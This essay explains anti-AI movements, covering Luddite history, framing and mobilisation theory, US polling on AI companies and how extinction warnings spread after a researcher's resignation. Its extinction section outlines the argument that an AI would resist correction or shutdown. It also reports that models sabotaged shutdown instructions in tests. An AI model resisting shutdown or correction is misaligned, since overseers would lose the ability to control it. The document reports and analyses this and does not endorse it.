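# Anti-tech and anti-AI movements: how anger at technology companies and fear of extinction mobilise people

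## What are anti-tech and anti-AI movements?

Anti-tech and anti-AI movements are loose collections of people and groups who try to slow, restrict or stop technologies they regard as harmful. Some object to one thing, such as a data centre at the edge of their town, while a few object to industrial technology as a whole. Opposition to artificial intelligence has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it draws on two different concerns. One is what the largest technology companies ("Big Tech", which today includes the leading AI developers) are doing now. The other is that a future AI system could end humanity. The journalist Sam Bright raises both in *The anti-AI uprising is here* (Bright, 2026), which lists the unpaid use of artists' work, the energy and water that data centres consume and the threat to whole industries, and adds that AI may also kill everyone.

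People from many backgrounds join these movements, for many different reasons. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a magazine feature from autumn 2026, finds scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren among those organising.

### Four things that share a label

The label "anti-AI" covers unease, organised lawful opposition, non-violent lawbreaking and violence. These are very different, and much of the confusion in arguments about them comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

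Unease is a feeling or an opinion. College students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). Booing takes little effort, and a student can do it without belonging to a group or wanting any particular policy.

Organised lawful opposition begins when people act on such a view together. Sociologists use the term mobilisation for the move from holding a view to acting on it, with or for others. On 18 May 2026, the day Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, there was a small protest outside the courthouse, where Ruwitch (2026), reporting for NPR, saw about half a dozen people waving anti-AI posters behind the lawyers.

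The next category is non-violent lawbreaking. On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI, an activist group from the San Francisco Bay Area, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices, according to the SF District Attorney. This was direct action, meaning that the protesters acted on their target themselves instead of asking officials to act. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, aged 68, of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse during a riot, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). "Riot" is a legal term here, and the conduct at issue was locking the door and refusing to leave. Kaufmyn later surrendered to serve her sentence. Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI*, a reposted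 news story, describes her as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail (a petrol bomb) at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and other crimes. He has pleaded not guilty in the state case and also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. On 8 July 2026 a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

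These distinctions apply to acts, and one organisation can engage in more than one kind. Stop AI chained a door in February 2025. Fifteen months later, Miles Cull (2026) photographed the group's protesters lawfully talking to the press outside the courthouse where Musk had just lost.

People can also have aims that most would find extreme without ever breaking the law. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a group called Anti-Tech Revolution that wants to dismantle the technological system entirely, by legal and non-violent means.

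Damage to property is hard to classify because it may injure nobody. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence, groups it with violence. His book *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) lists arson and sabotage among the tactics of anti-technology extremism, meaning supporting or using violence or sabotage because technology is seen as the enemy. Arson can easily kill, so there is a practical case for his usage. But it makes the Luddites, the most famous opponents of technology in history, partly extremists.

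### From the Luddites to ChatGPT

Those opponents were the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. They were skilled, and many of them worked with machines every day, so it is misleading to use their name as an insult for anyone who dislikes gadgets. According to the Lowy Institute, they first sought negotiation, regulation and protection for their trades, and some of them turned to machine-breaking only after those efforts had repeatedly failed. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Breaking an employer's machines put pressure on him much as a strike would. Some Luddites also attacked the owners.

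Farm labourers followed in the 1830s, destroying threshing machines in the Swing Riots. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) treats both episodes as early examples of collective action against technology under economic pressure, and notes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

The name "Luddite" came back in the 1980s. In 1984 the novelist Thomas Pynchon asked in the *New York Times* whether the Luddites' cause deserved support in the age of the personal computer. Domus' *The new Luddites, railing against the use of artificial intelligence* (2024) dates the American revival to that moment. Over the next decade or so, writers such as Chellis Glendinning and Kirkpatrick Sale called themselves neo-Luddites. Their complaint was broader than the weavers', less about wages in a particular trade and more about what technology was doing to the natural world and to relations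 between people. Almost all of this activity was writing and talk. The best-known exception is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed people in the name of ending industrial society.

In the late 2010s the target changed again, from technology in general to a handful of companies, and some of the sharpest opposition came from their own employees. In March 2018 reports revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding that Google withdraw, and several resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

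After ChatGPT, AI became the main target of complaints. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Thousands of people, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed it, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike the same year, partly for rules on the use of AI in their work. Since then the activist Guido Reichstadter has gone on hunger strike to protest against Anthropic's part in the race towards human-level AI.

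### Three kinds of threat

Lubrano finds three recurring themes in this history, and they are a convenient way to sort what people are afraid of.

The first is material, because technology threatens livelihoods by changing how goods get made and who gets paid for making them. The Luddites are a clear example, and the screenwriters' case is similar.

He calls the second theme ontological security, roughly a person's settled sense of who they are and how they belong with others. On this view, technology erodes people's connection to each other and to nature. The neo-Luddites mostly argued this way. AI gives the worry a new form because it can write, draw, and keep someone company. Jedlička observes that many people already feel threatened by AI's advance into what they had regarded as sacred human territory.

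The third theme is the existential fear that technology endangers humanity's survival. Lubrano does not present these themes as survey findings, and real complaints often involve more than one. A screenwriter who objects to AI scripts may worry about both rent and what writing is for, and may not know which worry is greater.

Lubrano also places the most violent strain of anti-technology thought in the existential category, but fearing extinction from AI does not put someone part of the way to violence. The extremists he has in mind regard the existence of modern technology as intolerable and have given up on reforming it, whereas the people who signed the pause letter wanted laboratories to wait six months. Both groups use the language of survival, but they disagree about nearly everything else, including whether technology is worth having. Lubrano calls the extremists a fringe and warns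 that treating them as a grave threat to society could reinforce their story about society.

### How a complaint becomes a call to act

People can attribute their fear and anger to different causes. An illustrator who has lost her clients could blame image generators, the companies that trained them, weak copyright law, stingy publishers or her own bad luck, and only some of these explanations lead to protest. Activists spend much of their effort persuading people to accept one that does.

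Sociologists call the product of that effort a frame: a way of presenting a problem that identifies what is wrong, who is to blame, what to do about it and why to act now. They took the term from Erving Goffman, who held that frames help people make sense of events. The standard account of frames in social movements comes from Robert Benford and David Snow, whose *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000) divides framing into three tasks.

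Diagnostic framing means identifying a problem and assigning blame for it. People who agree on the problem may still disagree about who or what is to blame. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, groups that all feared nuclear war quarrelled bitterly over whether the danger came from the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline, or one or both superpowers. People may also direct their anger at someone other than those they blame. In one survey, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

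Prognostic framing means proposing a remedy and a way to get it. The diagnosis seems to narrow the choice of remedy. A union contract or a new law might fix a problem caused by greedy companies, but neither will fix one caused by the technology itself. Movements often split over what remedy to seek and how to get it. American opponents of the death penalty, for example, divided into those who campaigned to abolish it and those who worked to save individual clients.

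Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. Benford found that disarmament activists used four kinds of reason: the severity of the threat, its urgency, the efficacy of action (whether it would work) and the propriety of action (whether it was a duty). The more activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear danger was, the less they felt that anything they did could help, and they made up for this by appealing to duty. That finding comes from a single movement, but warnings of extinction from AI also stress a severe and urgent danger, and may have a similar effect.

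As a diagnosis, the slogan "F*ck AI" has a culprit and almost nothing else. An illustrator who chants it may mean image generators, a warehouse worker may mean the software that sets his shifts, and a member of Stop AI may mean a superintelligence that does not exist yet. The paper on the slogan finds the same vagueness in government, where laws and guidelines define "artificial intelligence" very differently. The slogan also blames a technology and leaves out the people who build and sell it.

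It offers no prognosis, because someone who agrees with every word could support a ban, a boycott, a tax or nothing at all. The motivation it offers is anger and the comfort of hearing other people shout the same thing, but nothing in it suggests that shouting will achieve anything.

A vague slogan can still be useful. Benford and Snow borrow a distinction between winning agreement and producing action, or "moving people from the balcony to the barricades". Two vague words are good for winning agreement because people with incompatible complaints can all use them. The pause letter was much more specific. Its signatories blamed laboratories racing to build ever larger systems, called for a remedy lasting a set number of months, and gave a reason to hurry. Far fewer people could sign it in good conscience than could chant the slogan, but those who did had agreed on a request that a laboratory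 could grant or refuse.

### Why anger is not enough

Neither a well-made frame nor a grievance is enough to produce a movement. A grievance is a wrong that people feel and blame on someone, whether or not the facts support them. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, challenged sociologists' usual assumption that protest arose where enough people were angry enough. They pointed to several studies that had found little or no link between deprivation and willingness to join in, and proposed assuming instead that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with support. If so, discontent cannot explain why a movement appears in one place and not in another, but money, labour and organisation might.

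Their example is Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. The elderly needed money for medical care, but the groups of senior citizens who lobbied for the scheme formed only after the legislation was before Congress, when a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO union federation brought them together. The American Medical Association had been claiming that old people were not complaining.

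The economist Mancur Olson described the underlying problem in 1965. If campaigners win safer AI, everyone benefits, including people who didn't take part, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Organisations get round this by making participation easier or more rewarding, and by drawing on supporters who give time or money without expecting any personal benefit. McCarthy and Zald therefore distinguish a movement, which they define as just a set of shared preferences for change, from the organisations that try to put those preferences into effect. By their definition, a poll showing widespread worry about AI is evidence of a movement, but it is a poor guide to how many people will protest.

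They probably pushed the point too far, especially by suggesting that organisers can sometimes create the grievance as well. In *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, Jenkins (1983) includes discontent as a cause, along with resources and political opportunity, but still argues that how well a group is organised matters most.

Opportunity means the openings that a political system gives to people with a complaint. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) traces the idea to Peter Eisinger's study of riots in American cities in the late 1960s. Riots were most likely in cities that were neither very open to residents nor completely closed. Residents of open cities used good official channels instead, and repression discouraged riots in closed ones. Herbert Kitschelt later compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and concluded that openness also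 shaped tactics, with activists working through institutions that let them in and confronting those that kept them out.

This theory also has a weakness, because almost anything can count as an opportunity in hindsight. Meyer reports that relatively few studies have tested it against rival explanations, with mixed results. Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, argues that threats as well as opportunities help turn grievances into sustained campaigns. That seems a better fit for people who are organising because they fear what AI will do next.

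Still, resources and openings largely explain why 4,000 people signed a petition at Google and about six stood outside a courthouse. Google's employees already shared a workplace, their employer needed them, and the contract they objected to was coming up for renewal. Strangers who dislike AI have none of these advantages. Jedlička thinks that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI but expects them to grow, partly because the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines. In 2023, screenwriters already had a union, and its contract with the studios was about to expire.

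## What do people hold against the large technology companies?

Pollsters usually ask Americans about AI itself and less often about the companies that sell it. Most of the answers about AI are negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that had recruited people at random, leaving out the many polls that anyone can sign up to answer. The wording of the questions affected the results. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. More concerned was the answer of 52%, while 9% were more excited and 37% took the middle option of feeling both equally. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, offered no middle option. It found that 55% expected AI to harm their daily lives more than it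 helped, while 34% expected the reverse. A year earlier the split had been 44% to 38%.

At least one poll is an exception. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), an October poll, 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. The month before, unfavourable views had led by nine points. Part of the explanation may be that someone can like a chatbot and still expect AI to be bad for the country.

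Dislike of AI is also milder than headlines suggest. In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative, a slightly worse balance than for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, published in The New Republic that spring, describes the industry as less popular than ICE. But 47% of voters felt very negative about ICE, compared with 22% for AI. More than a quarter were neutral about AI, compared with 6% for ICE.

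### What each complaint rests on

Job losses are the most familiar worry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 30% of people in work were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Much of the evidence behind this fear consists of forecasts, and some of the gloomiest come from the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. People who fear AI's effect on work are therefore, to some extent, believing what its developers say. AI experts are generally more optimistic. The New Republic cites figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index in which 73% of experts, but only 23% of the public, were positive about the long-term effect on jobs.

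A related complaint is that a few companies and their owners will take most of the money and power. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, showed voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Forty-four per cent agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI is working "to install a rich and powerful elite". That figure deserves some caution, because the publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, and because it is easy to agree with a stirring quotation. The evidence that the market is concentrated is firmer. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that the four most widely used chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, made by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta respectively. The last three companies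 were giants before chatbots existed. But market share doesn't show who will end up with the gains, so that part of the complaint is still mostly a prediction.

The evidence on lobbying is much better, because companies often have to take a public position. According to the New Republic, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put millions of dollars into a super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on elections) that opposes state regulation of AI. OpenAI also backed a bill in Illinois that would shield it from liability for large-scale harms caused by its models. Anthropic opposed the bill, so the companies do not all want the same laws. Toscano and Stone recount that Republican leaders in Washington twice tried and failed to add a block on state AI laws to must-pass legislation. President Trump then ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. In a Quinnipiac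 poll, however, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

People object to how much electricity and water data centres use. These are the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. A Quinnipiac poll found 65% against having one built in their community and 24% in favour. Given a list of three reasons, 72% of opponents picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The New Republic points to Virginia, the centre of the American building boom, where one projection has household electricity rates rising by up to 25% by 2030. Virginia is unusually exposed, though, and data centres may not account for the whole increase. Microsoft evidently thinks the complaint has some force, because in January it promised to subsidise electricity rates and limit water use where it builds. There is no independent check on whether it does.

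Data centres were also the fastest-growing complaint in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, of 1,330 adults in February and March and of 1,320 in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Because 1,241 people answered both surveys, the researchers could check that individuals had changed their minds. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely moved over the same months, so people seem to have turned against local data centres without thinking any worse of AI.

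Even more people worry about privacy. Annenberg researchers asked about AI's likely effect on thirteen areas of life, though not all in the same survey. The worst result was for personal privacy and data security, which 69% expected AI to harm and 6% expected it to improve. Reporters have already documented American immigration authorities using AI surveillance tools and pooled government records, which cover citizens as well as migrants. Military use divides people more evenly. Quinnipiac found that 51% opposed letting the armed forces use AI to select targets and 36% supported it, while opinion on using AI for security surveillance was almost evenly split. Governments decide how to use these tools, but critics blame companies for agreeing to supply them. Google employees made this criticism over Project Maven in 2018.

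Harm to children produces the strongest demands for punishment. About 80% of Toscano and Stone's national sample wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 63% opposed children having AI friends or companions, including 23% who would allow it in exceptional cases. The evidence of harm consists largely of individual cases. In 2024 a 14-year-old died by suicide after long exchanges with a companion chatbot. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, and over 30 described crises that they linked to chatbot use, including psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts. These cases cannot show how common the harm is, or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

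Artists, writers and musicians complain that companies trained AI on their work without asking or paying them. The companies generally do not deny using copyrighted material but argue that the law allows it, and American courts are still deciding when it does. In the Annenberg poll, 43% expected AI to harm the creative arts and 22% expected it to benefit them. The question was about AI's general effect, so the answers are weaker evidence of opinion on this complaint. Someone who dislikes AI-generated pictures could expect harm without having an opinion about consent.

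### Who is most hostile, and whom they trust

Young adults are more pessimistic about AI than older people by some measures. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of people under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z (defined there as people born from 1997 to 2008) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. According to the New Republic, Gallup found that the share of young people who are angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%. But the generations hardly differ in how many are "very concerned", so calling this a revolt of the young would be an exaggeration.

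Young adults use chatbots more than older adults do, so unfamiliarity does not explain their hostility. Across the whole population, however, people who use AI more tend to view it more favourably. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may win people over, or people who dislike it may avoid using it.

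Concern about AI also varies by sex and party. Quinnipiac found that 44% of women were very concerned, compared with 32% of men, and 49% of Democrats, compared with 28% of Republicans. The parties were closer on data centres in the later Annenberg survey, in which 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed having one in their area.

People who distrust the companies mostly do not trust the government to control them either. The chart in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of adults with little or no confidence in each:

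| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

More people doubt the government as a regulator than doubt the companies, although the two questions differ, since one is about competence and the other about conduct. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the party whose supporters were more doubtful of the government also changed. This suggests that many people's answers partly reflected their views of the president.

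General measures of trust are more mixed. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% for the presidency and 9% for Congress.

### How blame reaches the companies

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism and political violence, proposes two mechanisms that connect these complaints to anger at particular firms and people. He builds on Lubrano's three themes of material, ontological and existential threat, but focuses on AI.

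He calls the first mechanism the accountability gap, meaning that AI can do harm without anyone identifiable having decided to do it. Suppose an algorithm turns down a woman's claim for benefits. The engineers who designed the system knew nothing about her, an agency bought it, and an official followed its output. None of them chose to refuse her claim, and an appeal may be slow or expensive, but she still wants someone to answer for the refusal. Veilleux-Lepage suggests that she then blames whatever visibly represents the system, such as a well-known company, its chief executive or a data centre.

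The second mechanism is the tempo problem, in which technology spreads faster than institutions can remedy the harm it causes. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, whereas regulators, labour protections, welfare systems and schools take years or decades to adapt. Some of the people harmed in the meantime conclude that they have no legitimate way to get help, and a few of them may turn to illegitimate means. In this account, speed leads to violence indirectly, through people's belief that nobody will help them, and that belief can be mistaken.

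Veilleux-Lepage's framework is theoretical. He says he has not tested it against representative data and does not predict how often violence will happen. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people live with these frustrations while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them, so he treats the grievances as a background condition, not a sufficient cause.

The accountability gap explains some complaints better than others. It fits complaints about automated benefits decisions, where responsibility is scattered. It seems unnecessary to explain complaints about lobbying or military contracts, because Brockman chose to give his money and companies signed the contracts. People who blame companies for those things may be right about who did them. A fair test would compare whom people blame when an automated decision harms them with whom they blame when a human official makes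 the same decision.

Polls offer some support for the tempo problem, since two-thirds of Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively. But people can doubt regulators without believing that nothing can be done, and opponents have already got data-centre projects delayed or cancelled.

### Why wide dislike has produced little political action

AI has not become a bigger political issue, which is surprising if so many people are unhappy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether one reason is that politicians have not given voters a story about AI to rally around. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

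The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read a different short statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, and the fourth read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The third version combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing.

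Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and which policies they preferred. They could also support one of three real petitions on Change.org (optimistic, pessimistic or balanced), or none. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each so people would not worry about being identified.

Among people who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

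Willingness to sign fell by 3.0 points among people who read the optimistic statement (p = 0.017) and by 3.5 among those who read the balanced one (p = 0.005). The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act but had no significant effect on willingness to sign, which is the more discouraging result for anyone trying to organise against AI. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too sweeping, because the reduction came only from the two statements that included something positive about AI.

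The largest drop was from the almost 43% of the whole sample who said they would sign a petition to the about 3% who did so when a link appeared on the survey's final screen. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read, so the experimental results cover only stated willingness. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again around the turn of the year, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

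Battiston and colleagues think parties hold back because nobody yet knows who will win and lose from AI, which makes it hard to tell whose side to take. They also think a party would gain little from an extreme position because the public's views are moderate. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test how parties decide. It also took place before opinion worsened in 2025 and 2026, and its statements were about jobs and the economy. A speech about a child's death or a rising electricity bill might have had more effect.

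The American polls suggest further reasons. Most people expect AI to hurt other people's jobs more than their own, and they dislike it only mildly. It may also rank low among their priorities, although the evidence on this is poor. NBC News asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country from a list of nine that did not include AI, and only 1% volunteered something else.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI, either. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, an account of the first Annenberg survey, reports that 24% thought Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would have handled AI about equally well, compared with 7% for immigration. A voter angry about AI therefore has no obvious candidate to support. Toscano and Stone found some sign that voters would welcome one. When they randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and policies, voters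 said they would be more likely to back a candidate who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The researchers advise taking such statements "with a grain of salt", and the fact that only 3% signed a petition supports that advice.

Opponents of a data centre don't face most of these obstacles. A resident can see who wants to build it, how it might harm her and which officials will vote on it, and she can go to the meeting with neighbours who share her complaint. McCarthy and Zald would expect people to organise more readily against a data centre than around a general dislike of AI.

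## How does the warning of human extinction bring people into activism?

People who fear that AI will kill everyone have a less tangible target than a data centre's neighbours do, because the machine they fear does not exist yet. Few of them know which official to contact, but some still protest. They use existential-threat framing, which presents AI as a danger to humanity's survival and therefore as a reason to act at once.

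### The argument in plain steps

Some writers on extinction worry that people will use AI to make something terrible, such as a biological weapon, or will cause a disaster with it by accident. More of them worry that an AI system will do the harm itself, because its goals conflict with human interests. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning behind this worry roughly as follows:

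1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want a machine to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and keep its goal unchanged, because otherwise it is less likely to succeed.
3. An AI system that can improve itself could use its new abilities to improve itself again, and might soon be far more capable than any human.
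4. People would notice that it was not doing what they had intended and try to correct it or shut it down. It would resist.
5. A system so far ahead of us would win.

The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. Advanced models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and AI already speeds up the research that produces new AI. But determined humans could still defeat a system that resists in a test, and faster research might not lead to runaway self-improvement.

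Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. People who accept the claim usually reply that a system could understand what humans value without wanting it. Nobody can settle the question by experiment before such a system exists, so most people who hear the warning have to decide whom to believe.

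### What makes it an unusual call to action

People who hear that AI may kill them cannot check the claim themselves, as they can check a rise in their electricity bills. They have to rely on experts, and many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that build them. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders, and 24% had some or a lot. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of people who go from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a fifth trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, though university researchers were among the more trusted sources.

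Activists don't have to convince people that AI will probably cause human extinction, because even a small chance may seem worth acting on. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of losing all of them amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. But nobody has measured the probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that researchers may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

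Activists also give a short deadline. Vael Gates, who founded the advocacy group Humans in Control, wrote in November 2026 that the window for slowing AI down is probably short and that too few people are acting on that. A deadline is a good reason to join now, but it can pass without a disaster. Laboratories kept building more powerful systems after the pause letter of 2023, and humanity has not gone extinct. The signatories can fairly reply that they were worried about where the race was heading, but people who remember the letter may take the next deadline less seriously.

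The warning of human extinction gives people of any party or trade a reason to care, because if it is right, everyone is a potential victim. But it does not give them a way to organise, since no union or membership list covers everyone. The temptation to leave the work to others, which Mancur Olson described, is also strongest in a group this large, because one more protester changes the odds very little.

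The remedy is a further difficulty, because a pause works only if rival companies, and probably rival countries, also pause. Someone convinced of the danger must also believe that a protest can help bring about an agreement between them.

### From specialist forums to the public

The idea is much older than ChatGPT. The mathematician I. J. Good described a self-improving machine in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that for years the claim circulated mainly among AI researchers and on forums linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

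Two short texts brought the warning of extinction to a wider public in 2023. The pause letter came out in March. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Academics and politicians signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives could sign it easily because it didn't blame anyone or call for anyone to stop doing anything. Still, activists could now say that the people building AI had signed the warning.

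In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, went much further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to halt its development worldwide. Their argument is a complete frame, with a culprit, a remedy and a reason to act quickly. But readers have to believe more to accept it than to accept the sentence from 2023. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can support much of what Yudkowsky and Soares want without agreeing with the book's title.

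Many of the best-known people in AI give similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". By 13 September his thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). X can count several views from the same person, but earlier warnings drew far fewer views. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about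 a million in two days. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development, which also attracted less attention than Coxon's thread.

Coxon was unusually credible. He told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Some people took his post for fear marketing, because Anthropic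 was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building AI.

Lichtenberg suggests two reasons why this warning spread so much further than the others. One is that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were ready to believe the worst of the industry. The other is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right. The newsletter Interconnects also points out that fear attracts attention, but Leike's and Sharma's warnings were frightening too, so fear alone cannot explain the difference.

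Politicians responded within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, organised a briefing for his colleagues. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown. Campaigners also gathered outside Downing Street to demand stronger safeguards, and in just over a week Hubinger's estimate had become a headline, in IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

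### How many people believe it

Polls disagree on whether most Americans fear extinction from AI or very few do. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities reworded and repeated some of YouGov's questions, partly because its researchers thought "concern" was ambiguous. People might say they are concerned because they think extinction is likely, because it would be terrible, or because they lie awake worrying about it. More recent figures come from a Yahoo News poll, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and a magazine's poll of registered voters, discussed in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

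| Date | Poll | What Americans were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April 2023 | YouGov | How likely is AI to cause extinction? (no time limit) | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | How likely is that within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
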